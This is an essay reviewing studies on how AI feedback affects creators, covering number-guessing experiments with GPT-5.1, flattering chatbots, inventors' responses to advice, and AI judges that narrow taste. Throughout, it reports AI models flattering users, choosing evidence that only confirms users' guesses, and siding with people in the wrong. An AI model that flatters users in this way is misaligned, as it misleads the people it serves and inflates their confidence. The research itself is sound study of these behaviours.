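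Fame already seems to matter for books. *New Conference Paper* (Price, 2018) describes a model that predicted how many votes books would get in Goodreads' annual awards, with a correlation of about 0.61. The prestige of a book's author was one of the most important predictors. This doesn't prove that readers vote for books because their authors are famous, since prestigious authors may also write better books.

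Sales counts are another substitute for ratings, and they don't always favour the famous. As described earlier, a place on the *New York Times* bestseller list helped debut authors most, although few debuts make the list. Relying on sales counts would bring back the inequality and luck seen in the song markets.

Gatekeepers can rely on personal contacts instead. An editor who no longer trusts enthusiastic reports might read only what a few familiar agents send, which would shut out writers who don't know those agents. The Freelancer.com data can't show whether this happens, because in more than 99.9% of the applications that Galdin and Silbert studied, the worker and the employer had never worked together.

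## Does flattery make creators overconfident or stop them revising?

Private praise does harm only if authors believe it and act on it. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on people guessing number rules, discussing politics or describing quarrels. The most relevant tests of revision used emails and cover letters, which are very different from novels.

### A game in which agreement hides the mistake

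In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Each player saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The AI then showed another sequence that obeyed the rule, and the player guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even.

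Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by 2", and the AI replies with 8-10-12. That sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so the AI hasn't lied and the player has no way to notice the mistake. The sequence 2-8-14 would have shown the player that the guess was wrong.

People make this mistake without AI too. In the original game, which the psychologist Peter Wason ran in 1960, the rule was any three increasing numbers. Players proposed their own sequences and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess at the rule. Only six of the 29 players identified the rule on their first attempt, although 21 did eventually, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026).

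The table shows how players did when Batista and Griffiths varied the way the AI chose its sequences.

| How the AI chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

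Players who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified model. Random sequences probably worked better than deliberate contradiction because they rule out more guesses at once. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by 2", but the player can then guess "goes up in equal steps". The sequence 14-4-10 would disprove both.

A fifth group used an AI that was told to validate players enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about the sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, which is twice the default rate, though a gap this small could easily be chance. Players therefore seem to have failed mainly because they saw only evidence that fit their guess, not because the AI complimented them.

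### Why a sensible person falls for it

A player can reason perfectly and still be misled. Suppose the game uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20, and a player thinks "going up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely to be the rule. Eight three-number sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. If the AI picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the first rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second. Seeing it should raise the player's confidence in the first rule from 50% to 125/126, or about 99%.

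But an AI that picks sequences to suit the guess would show 8-10-12 just as often under either rule, so a player who knew this would stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that a group of ideal reasoners who wrongly trust the AI's choice of evidence gets no closer to the truth on average, while each of them becomes more confident in their initial guess.

Feedback on creative work can follow the author's guess in the same way. Naveed and Fain repeated the 2023 feedback test described earlier with GPT-5.4-mini. Excluding ties, the default model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when the user claimed to really like the piece, and in 2.2% when the user claimed to dislike it. So a novelist who says the slow opening builds suspense and asks whether it works may hear several good reasons why it does. Those reasons could all be true, but the novelist would have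 heard different ones after calling the opening dull.

The comparison with the number game is imperfect because a novel has no hidden rule to discover. Batista and Griffiths accept that in creative work it is often right for an AI to go along with the user's idea. An author who wants help writing a slow opening doesn't need an argument about it. But agreement becomes a problem when the same author wants to know whether readers will get past page ten.

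### Quarrels and politics

The best-known experiments on flattering AI concern personal conflicts, not art. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

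The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read either a supportive or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI.

| Effect of a supportive reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | up 43% and 62% | up 25% |
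| Willingness to make amends | down 21% and 28% | down 10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, so they may also be smaller for authors who know their manuscripts well. People also rated the supportive replies as 9% to 15% better and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them. Many called that AI "objective" or "fair".

The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which for an author asking about a manuscript would be the reader's.

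Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. Their experiments therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring overconfidence. It reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The flattering chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The third experiment separated chatbots that offered facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions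 that they are “better than average”*. The rise in extremity and certainty came from one-sided facts, while validation made people enjoy the chatbots more. This is consistent with the number game, where compliments alone seemed to do little damage.

A longer study found no such boost to self-image. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People who used the flattering AI rated themselves, relative to the average person, only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, a difference well within chance. They were also no more certain of their views than the neutral group, though more certain than people whose AI challenged them. Perhaps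 a boost from one chat wears off, or talking about politics inflates people's self-image more than talking about their habits does.

These experiments suggest that criticism lowers confidence more reliably than flattery raises it. In the number game, average confidence fell by 56.8 points with random sequences but rose by only 5.4 with the default model. Confidence must have started fairly high to fall so far, which left less room for a rise. When Naveed and Fain's participants discussed policy, their confidence fell in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first AI and 3.6% with the default one, though the average change in confidence did not clearly differ between versions. Rathje and colleagues' results are the main exception. If the pattern holds for authors, flattery would usually protect hopes they already had, and it would matter most to those whose hopes were too high to begin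 with.

### Do people revise less after praise?

In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a social media job. A few days later, everyone received a harsh critique of their letter, written by GPT-4, and a randomly assigned score of 4 or 2 out of 5. A 4 was therefore unearned praise for anyone whose letter was poor. Participants then revised their letters and had to add at least 30 words.

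People with the low score revised more. Similarity between the two drafts averaged 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one, where 1 means that both drafts used the same words in the same proportions. But the extra revision didn't produce better letters. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study gave the four groups average marks between 12.87 and 13.45 out of 20, and the differences were well within what chance could produce.

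Naveed and Fain's email study had similar findings. Their 198 participants drafted two emails without help, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person then got feedback at least twice from one version of the AI, which could comment on the emails but not rewrite them.

| Instructions to the AI | Average words added | Gain in quality (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
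| Put accuracy first | 14.65 | 0.34 |
| None (default) | 8.88 | 0.29 |
| Flatter gently | 6.69 | 0.32 |
| Flatter heavily | 8.78 | 0.24 |

The only statistically clear result was the gap in added words between the accuracy-first and gently flattering versions. An AI graded the emails, so the grades may have missed improvements that a human reader would notice.

Both studies suggest that kinder feedback leads to somewhat less revision, and neither found that this made the writing worse. The tasks may explain why, since a competent complaint about headphones has few faults to fix, whereas a novel can have a dull middle that takes months to repair. An author who is told that the middle is gripping would skip much more useful work than somebody who leaves eight words out of an email. But revising a novel can also make it worse, especially if the advice is bad.

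AI advice on stories tends to be generic and to miss a story's most serious problem, according to Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to avoid these faults, and it outperformed leading general-purpose models in automatic and human evaluations. Concrete suggestions contributed most to the improvement.

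Chatbots don't always encourage writers to stop revising. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people were more likely than AI models to say that a story had no issues, while the models commented more on style and on adding or removing information. A writer who keeps revising until a chatbot has no more suggestions might never finish.

AI feedback can improve revisions when a person checks it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 university students and 11 teaching assistants. Students revised their essays better when the teaching assistants could adopt or edit AI-suggested comments than when the teaching assistants worked alone. The teaching assistants also had detailed marking criteria, which most novelists' readers don't have.

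### Feeling better about the same work

In Yang and colleagues' study, half of the participants also received a short AI-written summary that put the critique in a positive light. The summary didn't change how much they revised or how good their letters were, but they rated their own effort and the quality of their revision at 5.62 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for people who saw only the critique. This is the most direct evidence that a pleasant AI message can make writers think more highly of a piece of work without improving it.

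Feedback can make creators overconfident even without praise. In *VizCrit* (2026), 36 novice designers used a tool that gave either concrete solutions to problems in their designs or textbook principles. Those who got solutions rated their own creativity higher than the others did, but independent experts saw no significant difference between the groups. The researchers suspect that steadily fixing problems gave people a sense of progress. Even blunt feedback, if given as a list of fixes, might therefore make authors overrate their books.

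Using AI can also lower people's opinion of their work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants rated their unaided work 5.40 for creativity on average and their AI-assisted work 4.48. They also felt less authentic and less motivated when they used AI. The AI helped make the work rather than judging it, so the result applies mainly to authors who also let a chatbot write for them.

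### The case for praise

Psychologists distinguish praise for the person ("you're a gifted writer"), the process ("cutting that scene was a good decision") and the outcome ("this chapter works"). In the best-known experiments, published by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck in 1998, children praised for their intelligence persisted less after a later failure than children praised for their effort. The usual explanation is that people told they are gifted may take a failure as proof that they aren't. An author might take a rejection letter the same way. Process praise is more useful for revision because the author learns which decisions to repeat.

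Harsh feedback can also discourage people. One of Yang and colleagues' participants "felt attacked" by the critique, lost interest in the task and changed only a few things. The positive summary made people feel more competent and more in control, and they thought the same critique was fairer. In the number game, 16.1% of the players who got random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose AI agreed with them. Being wrong repeatedly may have put off the players who got random sequences, or the sequences may have confused them.

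Novices may particularly value a critic who doesn't make them nervous. The eight designers who tried the AI tool in *FeedQUAC* (2025) felt less pressure getting feedback from it than from people. A beginner who would never show a first song to another musician might show it to a chatbot, and even flattering feedback could be better than none. But these studies lasted hours or days, so they can't show whether encouragement keeps beginners writing for years.

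Praise doesn't have to be flattery. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, an AI writing tool designed to avoid sycophancy by tying praise to particular achievements, such as a well-structured thesis, and combining it with criticism. Participants rated the tool highest for its balance of praise and criticism and lowest for its specificity. Specific praise is evidently hard to produce, even for people who try. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which general praise, or praise that hid a criticism, confused authors and discouraged revision.

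### Do people discount praise from a machine?

Writers may not be able to protect themselves from a chatbot's flattery just by dismissing it as automatic politeness. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written replies about a dispute. The researchers attributed the replies to either an AI or a person. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. The effect was also about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like.

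The employers described earlier learned to discount polished cover letters, but they could see how the people they hired turned out. Authors get such feedback much less often. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, a study that did not involve AI, shows that people can need repeated correction. Some participants took a first test with access to the answers, then predicted their scores on later tests without them. The half who were more prone to flattering themselves expected 6.58 on the second test and got 4.84. By the fourth, they expected 5.74 and got 5.11, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The other half showed no clear overconfidence on any of the tests.

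These people needed two or three honest tests in quick succession, but a novelist might wait months for each reply from an agent, and can't tell from a form rejection whether the book was bad or merely unsuitable. If the novelist consults a flattering chatbot after every rejection, the praise could undo some of what they learned from it.

People may also ask fewer friends for an honest opinion. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a flattering AI were more likely than those who had used a neutral one to feel they had talked it through enough. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, and the problems were personal. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI as sycophantic depended on it more and regulated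 their own studying less. This is a correlation, and students who already depend on AI may receive or notice more flattery.

### From emails to novels

The evidence on revision probably applies to creators better than the evidence on overconfidence, because it comes from people improving their own writing. It suggests that some authors would stop revising a little early. The evidence on overconfidence includes conflicting results about self-image, and thinking oneself cleverer than average is different from expecting a particular book to sell.

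Authors differ from these participants, and the differences could strengthen or weaken the effect. Authors care far more about a novel than participants did about an email to a property manager, so they may be more attached to praise. But they also choose their feedback, whereas the researchers usually assigned it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, so nearly half preferred something else. Bernoff's survey found that about half of the writing professionals who use AI already ask it to look for flaws. Flattery would then do the most harm to the authors who least want criticism, and they might have ignored it from a human editor too.

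A better test would be to give novelists either candid or flattering feedback for several months, ask them to predict how strangers would rate the finished book, and then have strangers rate it.

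## What does overgenerous feedback do to creative careers?

Flattery often changes none of the decisions that make up a creative career. For a novelist, these include whether to start a book, whether to carry on with it, how much money to spend on it, whom to send it to and when to give up.

### Another year on the novel

Suppose a novelist is deciding whether to work part-time for another year to finish a book. She would lose £12,000 in wages, but the pleasure of writing is worth £9,000 to her, so the year really costs her £3,000. Selling the book would be worth £30,000 to her, counting the satisfaction as well as the money. She should carry on if

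chance of a sale × £30,000 > £3,000

which means if the chance is above 10%. The table shows what happens when a chatbot's praise raises her estimate of that chance.

| Real chance | Her estimate before praise | Her estimate after praise | What she does | Average effect of the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 8% | Stops either way | None |
| 4% | 4% | 15% | Carries on instead of stopping | Loses £1,800 |
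| 12% | 12% | 25% | Carries on either way | None |
| 12% | 5% | 15% | Carries on instead of stopping | Gains £600 |

Praise changes her decision only if it raises her estimate above 10%. In the last row, it still exaggerates her chances, but it helps her because she had underestimated them by more. If she loved writing enough to give up £12,000 for the pleasure alone, she would carry on at any odds, regardless of feedback.

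Praise should also matter less for decisions that cost little. If sending the book to one more agent takes £15 worth of her time, it is worth doing at any chance of success above 0.05%, and most people who have finished a novel already think their chances are better than that. Flattery is more likely to persuade her to cut her hours at work.

Rejections would correct her mistake slowly, because where nearly everyone fails, failing is weak evidence that she is worse than the rest. Suppose the praise leaves her thinking that her yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 4%, which averages 12%. If she updates perfectly, a year of rejections lowers the average to 11.3%, a second year to 10.6% and a third to 9.9%, when she stops. If her real chance was 4%, she will have lost about £5,000 on average.

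No experiment has yet tested how a chatbot's praise affects novelists facing a decision like this one. The evidence comes from people who faced similar decisions with human advice or no advice.

### Why too many people enter

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people play a game about starting a business. Everyone chose at the same time whether to enter a market that had room for only a few. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and the others lost $10 each, so the entrants lost money as a group if more than five of them ranked too low to share the prize. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles.

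More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. This increase was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that the other volunteers also considered themselves skilled.

Private praise can lead people to make the same mistake. A novelist who hears that her manuscript is exceptional doesn't see the chatbot tell a thousand other novelists the same thing. Even if she suspects the praise is generous, she may not realise that her rivals are just as encouraged.

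Grieco and Hogarth dispute that overconfidence causes excess entry. They argue that people like uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, and their experiment supported this explanation. If they are right, giving authors accurate forecasts might do little to reduce the number who enter. Praise could still draw people in by making them feel competent, though the experiment didn't test that.

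### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

The best evidence on candid advice comes from inventors. Since 1976 a Canadian programme has assessed inventions for a modest fee, rating each on factors such as demand and competition. Cummer (1998), who headed the centre that ran the programme, describes the results in *Commercializing Inventions*. The programme advised about three quarters of its clients to stop. In 1996 researchers at the University of Waterloo, including the economist Thomas Åstebro, phoned 1,095 past clients to find out what had happened.

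| Rating | Inventors | Reached the market | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 24 | 25% | 91% |
| B: go ahead if further data are good | 45 | 11% | 83% |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 204 | 16% | 79% |
| D: doubtful, don't develop it further | 657 | 4% | 49% |
| E: definitely stop | 163 | 2% | 59% |

About 16% of the inventions rated A, B or C reached the market, compared with under 4% of those rated D or E. This gap overstates how well the analysts could forecast, because half of the inventors with a D or E took the advice and stopped, which guaranteed that they sold nothing. If every sale came from someone who carried on, about 7.5% of inventors who continued despite a D or E reached the market, compared with about 20% of those who continued after an A, B or C. The ratings were still useful, but far from certain.

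Cummer thinks the inventors who ignored the advice should clearly have taken it. Yet 30 of the 74 inventions that reached the market came from inventors who got a D or an E, because so many inventors got those grades. However, Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, found that 60% of the inventions that reached the market lost money, while six of the 75 returned more than 1,400%.

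For a rough guess at the effect of flattery, suppose the programme had told everyone to go ahead and the 418 or so people who stopped had carried on. At a 7.5% success rate, about 31 more inventions would have reached the market, and nearly 390 more people would have kept going without selling anything. The figure of 31 is probably an overestimate, since the people who stopped may have had weaker ideas.

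Even after candid advice to quit, 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time, according to *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007). Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Earlier spending also mattered, as inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference.

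*Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza, 2004) similarly found that optimism and an illusion of control kept inventors working after experts advised them to stop, while overconfidence had no significant effect. The more time inventors had spent on an invention, the more they discounted the experts' advice.

If writers are like these inventors, honest feedback on three chapters should change more decisions than honest feedback on a finished novel, and replacing a flattering chatbot with an honest one would leave many careers unchanged. But flattery that raises writers' hopes for a particular book may be more dangerous than flattery that makes them think they are good judges, because only the first resembles the optimism that kept the inventors spending.

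The advice seems to have been worth having anyway. Åstebro and Gerchak (2001), in *Profitable Advice*, estimated that under plausible conditions an evaluation was worth more to the inventor than both the fee (262 Canadian dollars in 1995) and the programme's full cost (about twice that).

The programme also became less generous over time, encouraging 30% to 35% of its early clients but only about 15% by 1998. Cummer says the analysts erred on the positive side while they were learning the job. Chatbot developers rarely find out whether a novel their system praised went on to sell, so they have less chance to learn the same lesson.

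Forecasts about novels might be much less accurate than forecasts about inventions, because an analyst can check whether a gadget works and what it would cost to make. If so, candid feedback on a novel would be less useful, and ignoring it would be less of a mistake.

### Early verdicts that stick

A generous or mistaken verdict can lead creators to make choices that damage their careers. It can also shape a career through other people's choices, even if the creator never believes it.

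Pianists who do well in Belgium's Queen Elisabeth competition tend to have better careers, but they might have had them anyway because they play better. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used the playing order to separate the two explanations. The order is drawn by lot, so it has nothing to do with talent, but it affects the result. Those who play on the first evening, or first on any evening, are less likely to rank near the top. Across the eleven competitions from 1952 to 1991, pianists who played on the last three of the six evenings took 28 of the 44 places in the top four.

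This is probably because each finalist has to play a new concerto written for the competition, which the judges don't know either. They may become less severe as they get used to it. Playing order therefore gives some pianists, by chance, a better rank than they earned. If these pianists also have better careers, the rank itself must have helped them.

Ranking higher in the competition apparently did help pianists' later careers. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) reports that when twelve critics later rated all 132 finalists on a combined scale of 0 to 48, each place higher in the ranking was associated with about 1.5 more points. The figure was about 2.4 points when the estimate used only the differences in rank that playing order and gender predicted. Better-ranked pianists also appeared in more record catalogues.

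Removing the contribution of talent should have lowered the estimate, but it went up, though the change is small enough to be chance. Gender is the weak part of the method. Women might have had fewer opportunities later for reasons unrelated to their rank, which would make the effect of rank look larger than it was, a problem the playing order doesn't have.

Uniform praise doesn't change anyone's ranking, so the piano study gives more reason to worry about gatekeepers' errors than about flattery. If festivals used an AI judge that favoured, say, more detailed stories, authors who happened to write that way could benefit for decades.

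Visual artists' careers also depend heavily on where they start. In *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) studied the exhibition records of almost half a million artists from 1980 to 2016. They ranked museums and galleries by how well artists' moves between institutions connected them to other well-connected ones, then compared artists by the prestige of their first five shows.

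| | First shows in the top 20% of venues | First shows in the bottom 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years later | 39% | 14% |
| Most recent shows in the top 20% | 58.6% | 10.2% |
| Average highest gallery price | $193,064 | $40,476 |

The second row covers only artists with at least ten shows, so it leaves out most of those who gave up early. A beginner at an obscure gallery has a much lower chance than 10.2% of reaching the top.

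Fraiberger and colleagues also simulated the artists' careers. The simulation matched real careers only when it took account of the prestige of an artist's past shows, up to about twelve of them. When an artist's next venue depended only on the current one, the simulated artists drifted towards middling venues, wherever they had started. Early shows evidently keep affecting an artist's career, or at least predicting it, for a long time.

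This doesn't show that the early shows caused the later success. As ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) argues, successful artists tend to have had early success whether talent or a lucky break was responsible, and a bigger dataset can't settle which. Fraiberger and colleagues partly answer this by assuming that talent doesn't depend on country of birth and finding that artists from some countries were far more likely to start at prestigious venues. That suggests access matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in the table access explains.

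### People who give up too soon

Of the artists who started at low-prestige venues, 240 broke through to the top. They had shown at a wider range of places than the others, with 70% of their first five shows at different institutions, compared with 49%, and they broke through within ten years. Praise that kept a young painter approaching new galleries during that period could be useful even if it were exaggerated. (Better painters may also simply have had more galleries to choose from.)

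The clearest evidence that performers quit too early again comes from piano competitions. *Competing for Equality* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) traced nearly every pianist in international competitions since 1890. Women are just under half of the contestants but 44% of finalists and 39% of winners. The gap was unrelated to the number of women on the jury or the number of rounds. But women were more likely than men to stop competing, especially after a weak first competition, and pianists' chances of winning rise as they enter more competitions.

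Some of that rise must come from weaker pianists dropping out, so the rise overstates how much a discouraged pianist would gain by staying. Still, the University of Aberdeen's *Play it again Sam?* reports research suggesting that young pianists use competitions to learn about their ability and develop their skills. A pianist who leaves after one bad result has had little chance to do either.

Buser and Yuan (2016), in *Do women give up competing more easily?*, found the same difference in the Dutch Math Olympiad. Girls who missed the top 1,000 needed to reach the next round were less likely to compete again a year later, while boys were unaffected. Maths isn't creative work in the usual sense, but the result shows that the same setback can discourage some people and not others.

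Uniform praise would encourage both the pianist who is about to quit too soon and the one who should have quit last year. In the novelist example, the first kind of person gains £600 and the second loses £1,800, so praise would produce a net gain only if it helped more than three people for each one it harmed. Other numbers would change that ratio, but the net effect would still depend on how many people are in each group, and nobody has counted them among creators who use AI.

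The sum also leaves out the audience. If one of the rescued novelists writes a wonderful book, thousands of readers gain, and they don't bear the losses of the novelists who fail. Invention has a similar pattern. Åstebro found that the average return across all the inventions was 11.4%, but the median return was negative even among those that reached the market. A few huge successes made up for everybody else's losses. A culture might likewise benefit from authors who persist against the odds, even if most of them would have been better off stopping. I think this is the best argument for generous feedback, but it relies on authors bearing losses for readers' benefit without knowing it.

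Luck makes it even harder to say who should stop. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) notes that in film, music and art, it is very difficult to predict when someone's most successful work will come. A chatbot that confidently told a songwriter to give up after two failed albums would be overclaiming as much as one that promised a hit.

Setbacks may even help. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of scientists, describes two ways this could happen. Failure can teach lessons and make people try harder, or it can drive out the less determined, so that those who remain do well later. Only the first benefits the person who failed. Early success can also bring recognition and confidence, which lead to more success. Cummer hesitated to make the programme's advice firmer because inventors who simply stopped might miss lessons they could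 use next time. Flattery also weakens the lesson, because an author who thinks that agents overlooked a brilliant book has no reason to write the next one differently.

People without mentors probably have the most to gain from encouragement. A conservatoire student has a teacher to explain that one poor result means little, while a self-taught pianist may have only a chatbot. But the chatbot could encourage the pianist without calling a dull performance thrilling. For example, it could truthfully say that pianists who keep competing tend to do better.

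### More submissions, with or without praise

If flattery keeps more people writing, agents and magazines should receive more submissions. But they should also receive more if AI makes books quicker to write, so a rise in submissions is poor evidence of flattery. MIT IDE measured 38-fold growth in the catalogue of self-published genre books. Either flattery or faster writing could have caused this, but faster writing is the more obvious cause.

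It helps to split the total into parts:

submissions = authors × books per author × submissions per book

AI drafting mainly raises the number of books per author, as with the novelist described earlier who went from one book a year to three. It may also bring in new authors who couldn't have finished a book before. Praise could raise any of the three parts, but its effect should be easiest to detect in the last. An author who believes her book is brilliant may try sixty agents instead of twenty and keep submitting for more years before she gives up.

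To isolate the effect of praise, researchers would need to compare authors who ask AI for feedback with authors who don't, including only those who write every word themselves. Even then, the authors who ask might be keener to begin with. The surveys of authors' AI use described earlier don't connect AI feedback to the number of submissions, so they can't show whether praise has increased it.

More submissions can make praise misleading even when the praise hasn't changed. Suppose an agent takes on ten authors a year from 1,000 submissions, and AI drafting then raises submissions to 3,000. If the new manuscripts are as good as the old ones and the agent still takes on ten authors, the average chance falls from 1% to 0.33%. An honest friend who repeated a forecast that was right before the rise would now be three times too optimistic. If most of the new manuscripts are so poor that the agent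 can reject them after a page, a good novel's chances will fall much less, but its author may wait longer for a reply.

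## Does a shared AI judge narrow taste?

Three times as many manuscripts would benefit readers if the manuscripts were all different. A common worry is that AI will make them alike, which rests on several separate claims. AI systems may write alike, so that books drafted with them resemble each other. AI judges may all rate the same books highly. And authors who want a high rating may write more of whatever the judge favors.

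Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, and only the claims about judges and approval concern feedback. For example, a chatbot that always compares time to a river might still recognise a better metaphor in an author's draft.

### AI systems often write alike

In 2024 Doshi and Hauser reported that generative AI made individuals' writing more creative but made the writing as a whole less diverse. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what AI models write on their own. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. They then scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers were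 also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen produced the same self-help motto word for word.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Describing time as a river and describing it as a thief are different ideas, but both metaphors are short texts about time. The paper found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

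It is also unclear whether people would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be imitating them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected AI had written most of them.

The similarity also depends on how people phrase the request. The most effective rewordings, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

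### How a judge could learn to like the familiar

Zhang and colleagues proposed *typicality bias* in 2025 as one explanation for why models write alike. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, the people who rate AI answers during training systematically prefer familiar text, and training then narrows what the model writes.

Training can amplify this preference just as it can amplify the slight preference for warmth described earlier. Let p be the chance that the model would have produced a text before this training, which is a measure of how typical the text is. Suppose that raters' liking for a text includes a bonus of a × ln p for being typical, and that the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour has a weight of b. Among texts of equal merit, training then pushes the chance of each one towards a value proportional to

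p^(1 + a/b)

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and that before training the model called time a river 60% of the time and a thief 40% of the time. Raters would pick the river only 52% of the time, a preference nobody would notice. But the exponent is 3, so training raises the odds in favour of the river from 1.5 to 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the trained model calls time a river 77% of the time.

This explains why a model might write familiar things. The reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, is itself an AI judge and might prefer familiar things in other people's work too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same data and warns that such models may turn subtle patterns in people's choices into much stronger preferences. Developers can easily miss this because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the rating instructions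 don't mention some of the raters' biases.

A chatbot trained to score highly with a reward model could plausibly pick up that model's taste as well as its style. But the evidence for typicality bias is mainly about what models write, and their choices would be a better guide to their taste.

### Do AI judges like the same works?

AI judges already agreed closely on simple creative tasks by 2024. *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (2024) had four models rate the creativity of unusual uses for everyday objects. Their ratings correlated at 0.77 to 0.87, and none of the models favoured its own ideas.

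Stories are a harder test because readers disagree about them so much. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave 60 pairs of AI-written stories to seven English and psychology students and to an AI judge. Both stories in a pair had the same premise, but one came from a model trained to reason before answering. The table shows how often the students and the AI judge preferred that model's story.

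| Models compared | Student readers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The students hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.07 on a measure where 0 is chance. One chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. The researchers checked for carelessness and concluded that the students wanted different things from a story.

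The judge combined several versions of Llama and Qwen, which hadn't written any of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own work. The researchers had also tuned it to match people's ratings of earlier stories. Its preference was mild: the reasoning models' stories scored an average of 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. But they scored higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, and even a mild preference can exclude almost everything else if the judge applies it every time.

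Jiang and colleagues found something similar using 25 human ratings of each answer. AI ratings followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed, or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because small errors can change the order of answers that are nearly tied.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

Two judges may agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors when marking work against set criteria, and that each company's more advanced models did too. Using better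 models may therefore not produce more independent opinions.

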